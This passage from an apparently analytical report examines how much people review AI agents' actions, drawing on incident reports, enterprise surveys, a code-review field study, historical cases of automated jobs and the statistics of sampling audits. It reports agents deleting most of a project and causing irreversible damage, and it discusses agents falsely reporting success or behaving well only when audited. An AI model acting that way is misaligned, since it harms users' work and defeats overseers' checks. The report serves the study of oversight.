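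Auto-approval was a factor in 80 of these reports, but nobody can tell whether it made damage more likely without knowing how often people used it across these tools. The individual cases show more about how the damage happens. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. This was sensible for that one job, but the protection stayed off afterward, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

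Among reports of harm or demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40 percent involved losses that the user could not fully recover. Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to undo. Severe losses are probably overrepresented, since people have little reason to publicly report a file they quickly restored. Still, the reports show that file changes on a user's own computer are not always reversible. In 42 percent of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the tools programmers use to restore earlier versions often don't apply.

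### Approval of irreversible actions

For its February study, Anthropic also had a Claude model classify 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73 percent figure as an upper bound because the model sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not.

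These totals do not show whether people review the irreversible actions. Actions without a person involved outnumber irreversible ones by more than 30 to 1, so people could have been involved in every irreversible action or in none. Irreversible actions are a small percentage of the total, but at this rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four of them.

People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The pattern fits the AI chain model, in which people check a smaller share of steps as chains get longer. It does not show that people neglect dangerous work, because a complex task such as writing a compiler may do no harm if it fails.

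Some users clearly do keep approval for serious actions. Vorwerck interviewed customers who mostly praised auto mode but made exceptions:

- An engineer at the driverless car company Nuro uses it for all his coding, but personally checks the code reviews that Claude writes for colleagues.
- A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure.
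- A manager at the health technology company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

These customers' examples show that people can accept automated review for routine work while keeping human approval for some tasks. Anthropic selected them to promote its product, so they do not show how common such exceptions are.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but many did not examine the requests closely. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than the others to approve without close review. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review,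 compared with 43 percent of the rest. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though it does not show that awareness causes carelessness.

When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for firm limits, visible actions or changes people can undo. Under the break-even rule, these features can justify less review even if the agent makes as many errors as before, because each error does less harm.

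## Field studies and surveys of organizations that deploy AI

A developer who lets an agent run without approval may work for a firm that still requires a colleague to check the finished change before it goes into the product. Individual users' settings therefore show only part of the human review that takes place. The rest depends on what firms require and whether their reviewers have time.

### A company that doubled its output of code

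*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and that other company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase.

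The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the company relied more on AI reviewers:

| Type of review | Earlier share of changes | Share at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
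| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not review less in total. If the number of changes rose from 100 to 310 a month, these shares imply that the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Careful review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review.

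This company's reviewers seem to have dropped checks because they ran out of time. Under the break-even rule, a firm would drop a check once its AI is reliable enough. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging. If reviewers had trusted AI's code more than their colleagues', they would probably have approved it faster.

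Delays grew before the company loosened its checks. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of merged changes took more than about 66 hours from the first saved work to merging. That figure fell in 2026, mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. For changes with a human comment, the same figure was 63 hours before output grew, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without human sign-off.

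Reviewers' pay was probably not the main obstacle to more review. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per change. A 15-minute review by someone who earns $60 an hour would cost $15. The company could probably have afforded more review, but it would have had to find more people who knew the code or wait longer for the ones it had.

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious errors, which would fit the low catch rates in experiments, or the AI reviewers may have caught those errors instead. It is also possible that more errors went unnoticed, since developers revert a change only when somebody finds a problem and decides to undo the whole change. He and his colleagues also found no clear sign that developers had to fix more bugs after merging AI-written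 changes, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

The number of errors can also grow while their share of changes stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold as output rose 1.8-fold. If each bad change does as much harm as before, the company's total losses grow even without a higher error rate.

This company put no limit on spending for AI tools and judged progress by the number of merged changes, which gave everyone a reason to merge more. Reviews also slowed at other firms, though those firms may have felt less pressure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, and their review time rose by 91 percent.

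### Whether review holds back finished software

Firms have a strong reason to drop human review if it keeps a large amount of finished code from reaching customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide some evidence on this from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent together raised commits (saved units of work) by 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent.

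The estimates for agents that work alongside the developer show where the gains shrink:

| Stage of work | Increase after adopting these agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Review by colleagues can explain only part of this decline, because growth had already fallen from 109 percent for commits to 65 percent for proposed changes before there was a proposed change to review. The further drop, to 20 percent for releases, reflects review, but also testing, coordination and decisions about when to release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did not measure review time, so they cannot separate these causes.

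Some of the earlier decline may also come from human review, since developers often read an agent's code before proposing it to colleagues. Some of it may not be a real loss, because AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the line count.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also built a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They fitted it to the data on autocomplete and found that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. They estimated that even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59 percent if human effort there stayed the same. A firm that has already sped up coding would therefore gain more by automating a later stage, such as review, than by speeding up coding further. Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion.

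Faster releases may be worth less than they seem. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use in the first three months after release did not rise for these apps, for new apps in Google's Play Store, or for new Chrome extensions. If customers don't want the extra software, a firm that drops review to release more of it takes on risk for little benefit.

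### VentureBeat's surveys

The technology news site VentureBeat has asked people at companies whether they let agents change live systems with no human review, relying only on automated tests. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the answers from respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents:

| Policy on unreviewed changes | July 2026 | August 2026 |
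|---|---|---|
| Already allow some, or are building toward it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August figure of 56 percent combines the 32 percent of organizations that already allowed changes without human approval and the 24 percent that were still working toward this. The 32 percent had dropped human approval only for specific low-risk agents or changes, where an error was likely to do the least harm.

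The fall from July to August is weak evidence that firms became more cautious. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. The July respondents were a separate group. The share also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88 to 61 percent, so the fall is not explained by August's group including more of them.

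Machine Learning Times reported that in an earlier survey, in June, two-thirds of firms allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them. If the three surveys are comparable, the share rose from about 67 to 75 percent and then fell to 56 percent, all in two months. Large companies seldom change their approval policies that fast, so differences in who answered probably explain much of the change.

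In VentureBeat's October survey, which Marshall (2026) describes in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, 47 percent of all respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. A firm that had stopped requiring human approval because of an agent's good record would have to test the agent again after replacing the model, which adds to the cost of working without approval.

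### Other surveys and agents outside software

Surveys by other organizations also find that firms want AI to have more autonomy but still require human approval. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most organizations still limited what agents could do alone. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that 90 percent of respondents to a survey by the software vendor Riverbed planned to pursue "autonomous IT" and 77 percent required human approval. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

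A company could truthfully say both that its AI acts alone and that it requires human approval. For example, it might let an agent restart a frozen program but require approval before the agent deletes a database. A survey would have to ask about particular actions to show whether firms require approval for the actions where errors would be most serious.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how firms use agents in fields including finance, insurance and human resources. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in live or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before it needed a person, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent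 relied on people to check whether the agent's output was correct.

Both figures could overstate human approval, because an agent may stop after ten steps to get information, and people may check its output only during development. The interviews give clearer evidence of approval. One team's agent diagnoses faults in computer systems and recommends a repair, which an engineer carries out. Another team's agent can only read data and write bug reports, so it cannot change the live system. Teams whose agents deal with outside customers often require human approval at critical steps.

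Waiting for human review also matters less to these firms than to a developer at a keyboard. Two-thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. One such agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, a job that would otherwise take staff much longer. If the agent saves hours, a short wait for a person to check its work still leaves most of that time saved.

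Pan and colleagues suggest that firms may keep people involved permanently by design, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. In their survey, 38 percent of respondents put technical performance, which includes reliability, first among their priorities in developing agents, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. If firms keep people involved mainly because agents make too many mistakes, they will have less reason to do so as agents improve. Agents have also become much more capable since the study ended in November 2025.

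Business leaders outside software teams were cautious at about the same time. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025 and found that 43 percent trusted AI agents only with limited or routine tasks, while 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes (Fortune, 2025). Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sell automation products, sponsored the survey, but they had little to gain from a finding that customers distrust agents.

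### Whether failures bring approval back

In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. One might expect a serious failure to make a firm restore human approval.

However, VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers the July survey, reported that firms whose tests had missed a failure were the most likely to remove people from the process. Firms that give agents the most freedom also give them the most chances to fail, so the failures may not have encouraged firms to drop human approval. A firm may also respond to a failure by improving the test that missed it, a one-time cost, instead of paying a person to check every later change.

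The share of firms that expected to keep human approval rose in August, but VentureBeat could not establish why, so the increase does not show that failures changed anyone's mind. VentureBeat questioned different people each month, so it also could not tell whether any firm had brought back a check it had dropped. A respondent who expects to "keep" human approval may work at a firm that never removed it.

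Firms' spending plans suggest that many intend to use both human review and automated tests. In August, 30 percent of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 21 percent for automated tests. Yet by then the share using OpenAI's testing tools had risen to 59 percent, from 31 percent in July. Plumb suggests that firms are willing to use automated tests to assess an agent's work, but not to authorize its release. If so, firms are using the tests to supplement human review, at least for now.

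### Policies and actual review

A firm could truthfully report in such surveys that people check most of what AI writes and still have lost much of its human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, a person still reviewed 68 percent of code changes at the end of the study, though only 21 percent had a human comment. The share reviewed carefully is probably higher than 21 percent, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say. But the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed flat, as one would expect if reviewers had less time for each change.

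The company's target metric, merged changes per engineer, reflected none of this. He and his colleagues recommend that firms also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go without human review. At the company they studied, the growing queue had largely determined which changes went without it.

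## Human operators who were removed or kept after automation

Surveys of AI agents cover only a few years, so they cannot show what happens to a human role after a machine has worked well for decades. In several older kinds of automation, people stayed for decades after a working machine existed and left only when something else also changed, such as a union contract or a safety rule.

Elevator and telephone operators did the work that machines took over. Flight engineers, locomotive firemen and second pilots are more like people who review AI, because part of their job is or was to notice what a colleague or a machine missed.

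### Elevator and telephone operators

The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Gizmodo quotes NPR contributor Lee Gray describing people who walked into an elevator, saw no operator and walked right back out. Manufacturers also had to add safety bumpers and automatic stopping. If those features came well after 1900, some of the delay was spent making elevators safe rather than persuading riders.

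Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike in New York as the turning point. *Trade Union Notes* (Keller, 1945) reported that elevator operators and maintenance workers in Manhattan's office and loft buildings voted 6,780 to 199 in May to strike. They walked out in September, and both sides had accepted arbitration by the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). Gizmodo says the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. This gave building owners a reason to automate beyond saving on wages.

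Many elevator operators kept their jobs for years after the strike. New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950, according to union figures in a news report reproduced by Realtime1960s (1963). By 1963 it had 10,000, and the union's president expected the job to disappear within a decade. Owners had removed operators even though some riders were still uneasy and some young women refused to board an empty car.

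Operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the American telephone company, so it could save an unusually large amount in wages by replacing them. Yet it didn't start installing mechanical switches until the late 1910s, although inventors had developed them in the 1880s, and it took nearly a century to finish replacing operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that almost every other activity in the business depended on how operators connected calls, so AT&T first had to adapt both the company and the technology. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the switches improved and local service areas grew.

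Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that AT&T mechanized more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940 and eliminated most operators' jobs there. The same basic invention had existed for about 30 years before that but had replaced hardly any of AT&T's operators.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen tended the fires on steam locomotives. American railroads kept them on diesels, which have no fire, under a 1950 national agreement. In 1962 a presidential commission found that freight and yard locomotives needed a fireman for safety only in rare situations. It recommended that a yard locomotive run without one only if it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

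The unions resisted, and in 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike. Time reported that the arbitrators found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary". They ruled that the railroads could eliminate 90 percent of the jobs, but only gradually, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). The award lasted two years. The two sides were soon back in court, and Corcoran (1970) was still ruling on the dispute seven years after the arbitration, in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*.

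In 1985, with 67,000 rail workers threatening to strike, another presidential board recommended phasing out the last 5,000 or so firemen's jobs by not replacing workers who left. The railroads had finished switching from steam to diesel 26 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The railroads had a strong financial motive throughout. They estimated that all the unnecessary work required by union rules, not only the firemen's, cost them $500 million a year, according to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*.

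### Flight engineers

After a series of accidents, American regulators ruled in 1948 that every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer, a third crew member who monitored the engines and other systems. Airlines objected that engineers no longer had necessary duties on domestic flights. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with a test based on the crew's workload, and it approved the DC-9 jet to fly with two pilots and no flight engineer.

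Unions and arbitrators often required a third crew member even after the law allowed two-person crews. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, yet United Airlines had to fly it with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. An arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two pilots on the same aircraft in 1971 because the airline flew in good weather and light traffic. Another arbitrator required three crew members at Wien, an Alaskan airline, in 1973. Wien's pilots went on strike when the company cut the crew to two in 1977, and they accepted the change only in 1979.

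The pilots' union then threatened a national walkout over a larger version of the DC-9. To avert it, President Reagan appointed a task force to decide whether new jets needed a third crew member. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, compared the safety records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
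|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Accidents involving crew error, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Accidents involving crew error, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s, and an extra person in the cockpit could hardly have prevented those injuries. The differences in the other two rows went in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of crew had indistinguishable records. By then, two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years.

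McLucas and colleagues examined near collisions that three-person crews had reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action. The third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of them. Voluntary reports also suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often. But the two pilots might have seen many of the other aircraft a moment later, and air traffic controllers were watching too. A check can therefore catch many errors and still prevent few accidents if other checks would have caught most of the same errors. For the same reason, human review added little in Anthropic's experiment once auto mode had blocked most of the dangerous commands.

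McLucas and colleagues found that safety did not justify a third cockpit crew member on the DC-9-80 or the upcoming Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called the decision a blow to the pilots' union. The decision came 16 years after the FAA approved the first DC-9 and settled the question only for new aircraft, since airlines still owned many jets with a flight engineer's station.

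### The second pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, according to a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. They see this as a possible step toward flights with a single pilot on board. Researchers tested the proposal in September 2024 with crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich.

In June 2025, EASA's researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for single-pilot operations with current cockpits (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). Their concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or becoming drowsy and the loss of cross-checking between pilots (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). Before reconsidering, EASA wants cockpits that can monitor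 a pilot's health and workload, detect security threats and provide automatic backups (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*).

The break-even rule shows why this case is hard to settle with evidence. Suppose a second pilot costs $1,000 per flight and a crash costs $1 billion. The second pilot is worth paying for if they prevent at least one crash per million flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that single-pilot flights crash less often than that, airlines would need about 3 million such flights without a crash. They cannot collect that record while regulators require two pilots. Supporters of two-person crews had an easier task in 1981 because airlines had already been flying smaller jets with two pilots for years.

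### Train crews and metro drivers

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court on the current crew-size rule. The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who deals with dispatchers, mechanical problems and emergencies. Some railroads have since cut crews to one. In July 2013 a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people.

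The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a minimum of two crew members per train in 2016. In 2019 it dropped the proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out that decision in 2021, and in 2024 the FRA adopted a two-person rule. Its reasons included longer trains, a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error, and tasks that a lone engineer cannot do well from the cab, such as setting a hand brake. The railroads objected that the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews were less safe. In August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one, holding that an agency can act on other kinds of evidence.

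The railroads argued that the FRA should have counted the second crew member's pay as a cost of the rule, because without the rule they would have switched to one-person crews. The court discounted this cost, partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews in particular cases, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. A large railroad can get that approval if it shows that one person would be at least as safe as two. Small railroads that do not carry hazardous materials only have to notify the FRA and follow some safety rules.

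The federal two-person train crew rule may not last. FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reported that the largest railroads have asked the Trump administration to repeal it, saying that hundreds of smaller railroads already run one-person crews successfully. But the administration has so far defended the rule in court.

Paris opened metro Line 14 without drivers in 1998 and finished converting Line 1, which had run with drivers since 1900, to driverless trains in 2012. Metro trains run on their own closed tracks, so driving one automatically is much simpler than driving a car automatically. Yet London's Victoria line, which has had automatic driving since it opened in 1968, still has an operator in the cab of each train.

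### A sedation machine that hospitals did not buy

Sedasys, a machine made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol and monitored them during procedures such as colonoscopies. A doctor or nurse could run it without an anesthesiologist. It cut the cost of sedation from about $2,000 per procedure to $150 to $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016).

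An expert panel recommended approving Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation system in May 2009, on condition that a three-person team be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first refused approval, and the company appealed. The agency approved the machine in May 2013 for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults (FDA, 2013). Four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, Gizmodo Australia reported. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016 because of poor sales.

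Engadget partly blames the commercial failure of Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine, on a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which eased only when the company limited the machine to routine procedures. A recall may also have contributed. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015), the manufacturer began it in May 2015, in the most serious category, because some disinfectants were damaging the control unit's plastic. Another possible reason is that Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business. The savings also may not have gone to the hospitals that bought the machine, since an insurer that pays the anesthesiologist would keep much of them.

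### What decided the outcome

| Role | When an alternative existed | What happened | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator operators in New York | 1900 | Fell from 35,000 to 10,000 between 1950 and 1963 | Riders' acceptance, safer elevators and perhaps the 1945 strike |
| Telephone operators at AT&T | 1880s | Replaced in over half the network between 1920 and 1940 | Larger markets, better switches and a reorganized company |
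| Firemen on diesels | 1959 at the latest | About 5,000 left in 1985 | Government boards and gradual attrition |
| Flight engineers on new jets | 1965 | No longer required from 1981 | A presidential task force |
| Second airline pilot | Not yet demonstrated | Kept | The regulator's standard of proof |
| Second crew member on freight trains | In use on some small railroads | Mostly kept | The 2024 federal rule |
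| Anesthesiologists for routine sedation | 2013 | Kept | Weak sales of the machine |

A large wage saving gives an employer a reason to keep trying to remove operators, as the railroads did with firemen, but the size of the saving doesn't explain how soon the employer will succeed. AT&T could save on wages for half its workforce, yet it waited about 30 years to start automating. Sedasys cut the cost of sedation by at least 90 percent and still failed.

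Unions clearly delayed the removal of operators on railroads and in cockpits, and they won gentler terms for people already in the job. They were less able to prevent the removal. New York's elevator operators voted to strike by more than 30 to 1, but most of their jobs were gone within two decades. Public distrust also seems to have slowed elevator automation without stopping it.

When safety records show no clear difference between larger and smaller crews, the decision to keep an operator depends a lot on who has the burden of proof. In 1981 McLucas and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a third crew member and concluded that airlines did not need one. In 2019 the FRA reasoned the same way about the second person on a train. Its 2024 rule instead requires a large railroad to show that one person is at least as safe as two, so the regulator can keep the second person without showing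 that they prevent accidents. EASA applies a similar standard to pilots.

Whether an operator is removed also depends on the possible harm and on how many people remain. A wrongly connected caller can try again, and an elevator can stop between floors without hurting anyone, but an airliner cannot stop in midair. Two pilots remained after airlines removed the flight engineer, and other crew members remained after railroads removed the fireman. The unresolved disputes are about removing the last person who could take over from a single pilot or engineer. On a train, that person is the conductor, who handles repairs and emergencies as well as watching the engineer, whereas the fireman's main duty had disappeared with the steam engine.

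Most of these causes of delay are weaker for AI agents. An elevator owner had to replace expensive equipment, and an airline had to buy new aircraft and negotiate with its pilots. A developer who wants an agent to stop asking for approval only has to change a setting, and a supplier can change the default for everyone. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users five months after introducing it. Few users of coding agents have to prove to a regulator that dropping human approval is safe. Firms can therefore remove approval steps much faster than employers removed operators, although the older obstacles still apply in hospitals, aviation and other regulated work.

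### Famous removals and forgotten cases

Elevator operators appear in so many accounts of automation because they are exceptional, and a reader who knew only such cases would badly overestimate how often automation eliminates an occupation. The economist James Bessen followed 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, elevator operator, according to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Fox News reported that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete.

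Bessen's count has its own bias because it includes an occupation only if it disappeared entirely. It leaves out telephone operators, although AT&T eliminated most of their jobs. It is also of little use for measuring changes in how much people check within a job. If a bank clerk stops rechecking a computer's sums, the census still records a bank clerk. With AI, too, most delegation may involve people keeping their jobs but reviewing less.

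Whether a job counts as kept also depends on when the count is made. A historian in 1960 would have listed diesel firemen among the workers kept after automation, but they later lost their jobs. The second pilot and the freight conductor could lose theirs after the next change in technology or law, so their cases show only that removal can take a long time.

The best-documented cases come from railroads, airlines and medicine, where removing a person led to strikes, hearings or applications for approval that left records. Unions and regulators are also most likely to delay removals in these fields. A manager who drops a check in an office usually leaves no such record, so the historical cases probably overstate how long human checks last in ordinary work.

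## Checking a sample or only the risky cases

A firm that can't afford to review everything its AI agents do can still review some of it. In a sampling audit, people check a random part of the work. In risk-tiered review, the firm sorts actions by the harm they could do, and people check only the highest-risk tiers. The two methods work well together because a random sample of the lower tiers shows whether the firm has misplaced dangerous actions there.

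### What partial review saves

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing all of them would take about 333 hours, or the daily work of about 42 full-time reviewers. If people review only the riskiest 100 and a random 2 percent of the other 9,900, they check 298 actions in about 10 hours.

If 0.1 percent of the lower-risk actions are wrong, agents make about 10 such errors a day. A reviewer who notices every error in the random sample would find one roughly every five days, by which time the agents have made about 50. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 percent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would find one about every 37 days.

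The sample therefore prevents almost no errors. But if reviewers earn $60 an hour, partial review saves about $19,400 a day, and under the break-even rule it is cheaper as long as errors in the lower tier cost less than $2,000 on average.

Sampling also lets a firm notice some increases in the error rate that it would miss if it stopped reviewing. If a model update raised the error rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, reviewers would see about two errors a day in the sample, and the firm would soon notice. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would be much harder to spot, since a month's sample would contain about 12 errors instead of 6.

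In the meantime, the errors do harm. Spreading a month's audits across each day costs no more than doing them all at the end of the month, and it gives an error less time to repeat. The firm can also cap the damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits on an agent, such as a sandbox, network restrictions and a spending cap. If an agent can refund at most $2,000 a day, its refunds can cost the firm at most $2,000 between daily audits. Few firms could set such a cap for an agent that gives medical advice.

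### How much a clean sample proves

If an agent's error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

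This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. The paper advises using it for samples of more than 30.

The last column below shows how long the firm in the example would need at 198 random checks a day:

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean samples needed | Time needed |
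|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |

A firm will probably replace its AI model long before four years have passed, and would then have to start again. A single error in the sample also raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one error in 300 actions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.6 percent.

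The required sample size hardly depends on how many actions the agents take. A firm with 10 million actions a day needs the same 300 checks to rule out a 1 percent error rate as a firm with 10,000. Sampling is therefore much cheaper per action for large firms, although their agents also make more errors at any given error rate.

If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of errors, 300 approvals in a row rule out only error rates above about 7 percent.

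### Whether audits deter errors

Auditing people can prevent errors even in work that nobody checks, because people who might be audited have a reason to do the work properly. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a safety inspector saves $50 worth of effort by skipping a check, and the employer audits 2 percent of checks. The expected penalty exceeds the gain if the fine is more than $2,500. Doubling the fine would let the employer halve the number of audits, although few employees could pay very large fines.

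Costly state verification is a related theory about which reports to check. In the economist Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender must pay for an inspection to learn how much a borrower has earned. If inspections follow a fixed rule, the best contract is ordinary debt, under which the lender inspects only when the borrower says they can't repay in full. A borrower who repays in full gains nothing by lying, so the lender doesn't need to check.

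By the same logic, a firm should check the reports that an AI could benefit from faking. If an agent was trained with rewards for finishing tasks, those are its reports of success. Most of its reports are probably of that kind, so the rule saves little reviewing. A firm that reviews only the cases an agent flags as difficult accepts its confident reports of success without checking them. This works if the agent's confidence is honest and accurate, but otherwise the firm will miss false claims of success.

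Becker's argument applies only partly to AI. A deployed agent pays no fine, and an audit next week does not change what it does today. A developer can use audit results in training, where rare audits with large penalties lower the average reward for an error as much as frequent audits with small penalties. But rare audits give the model few examples to learn from, and a model that could recognize audited cases might learn to behave well only in those. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes by people or AI. They are more likely to influence the people and companies involved with the AI, such as a supplier whose contract makes it pay for errors, or an employee who approves an agent's work without reading it.

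### Sorting actions by risk

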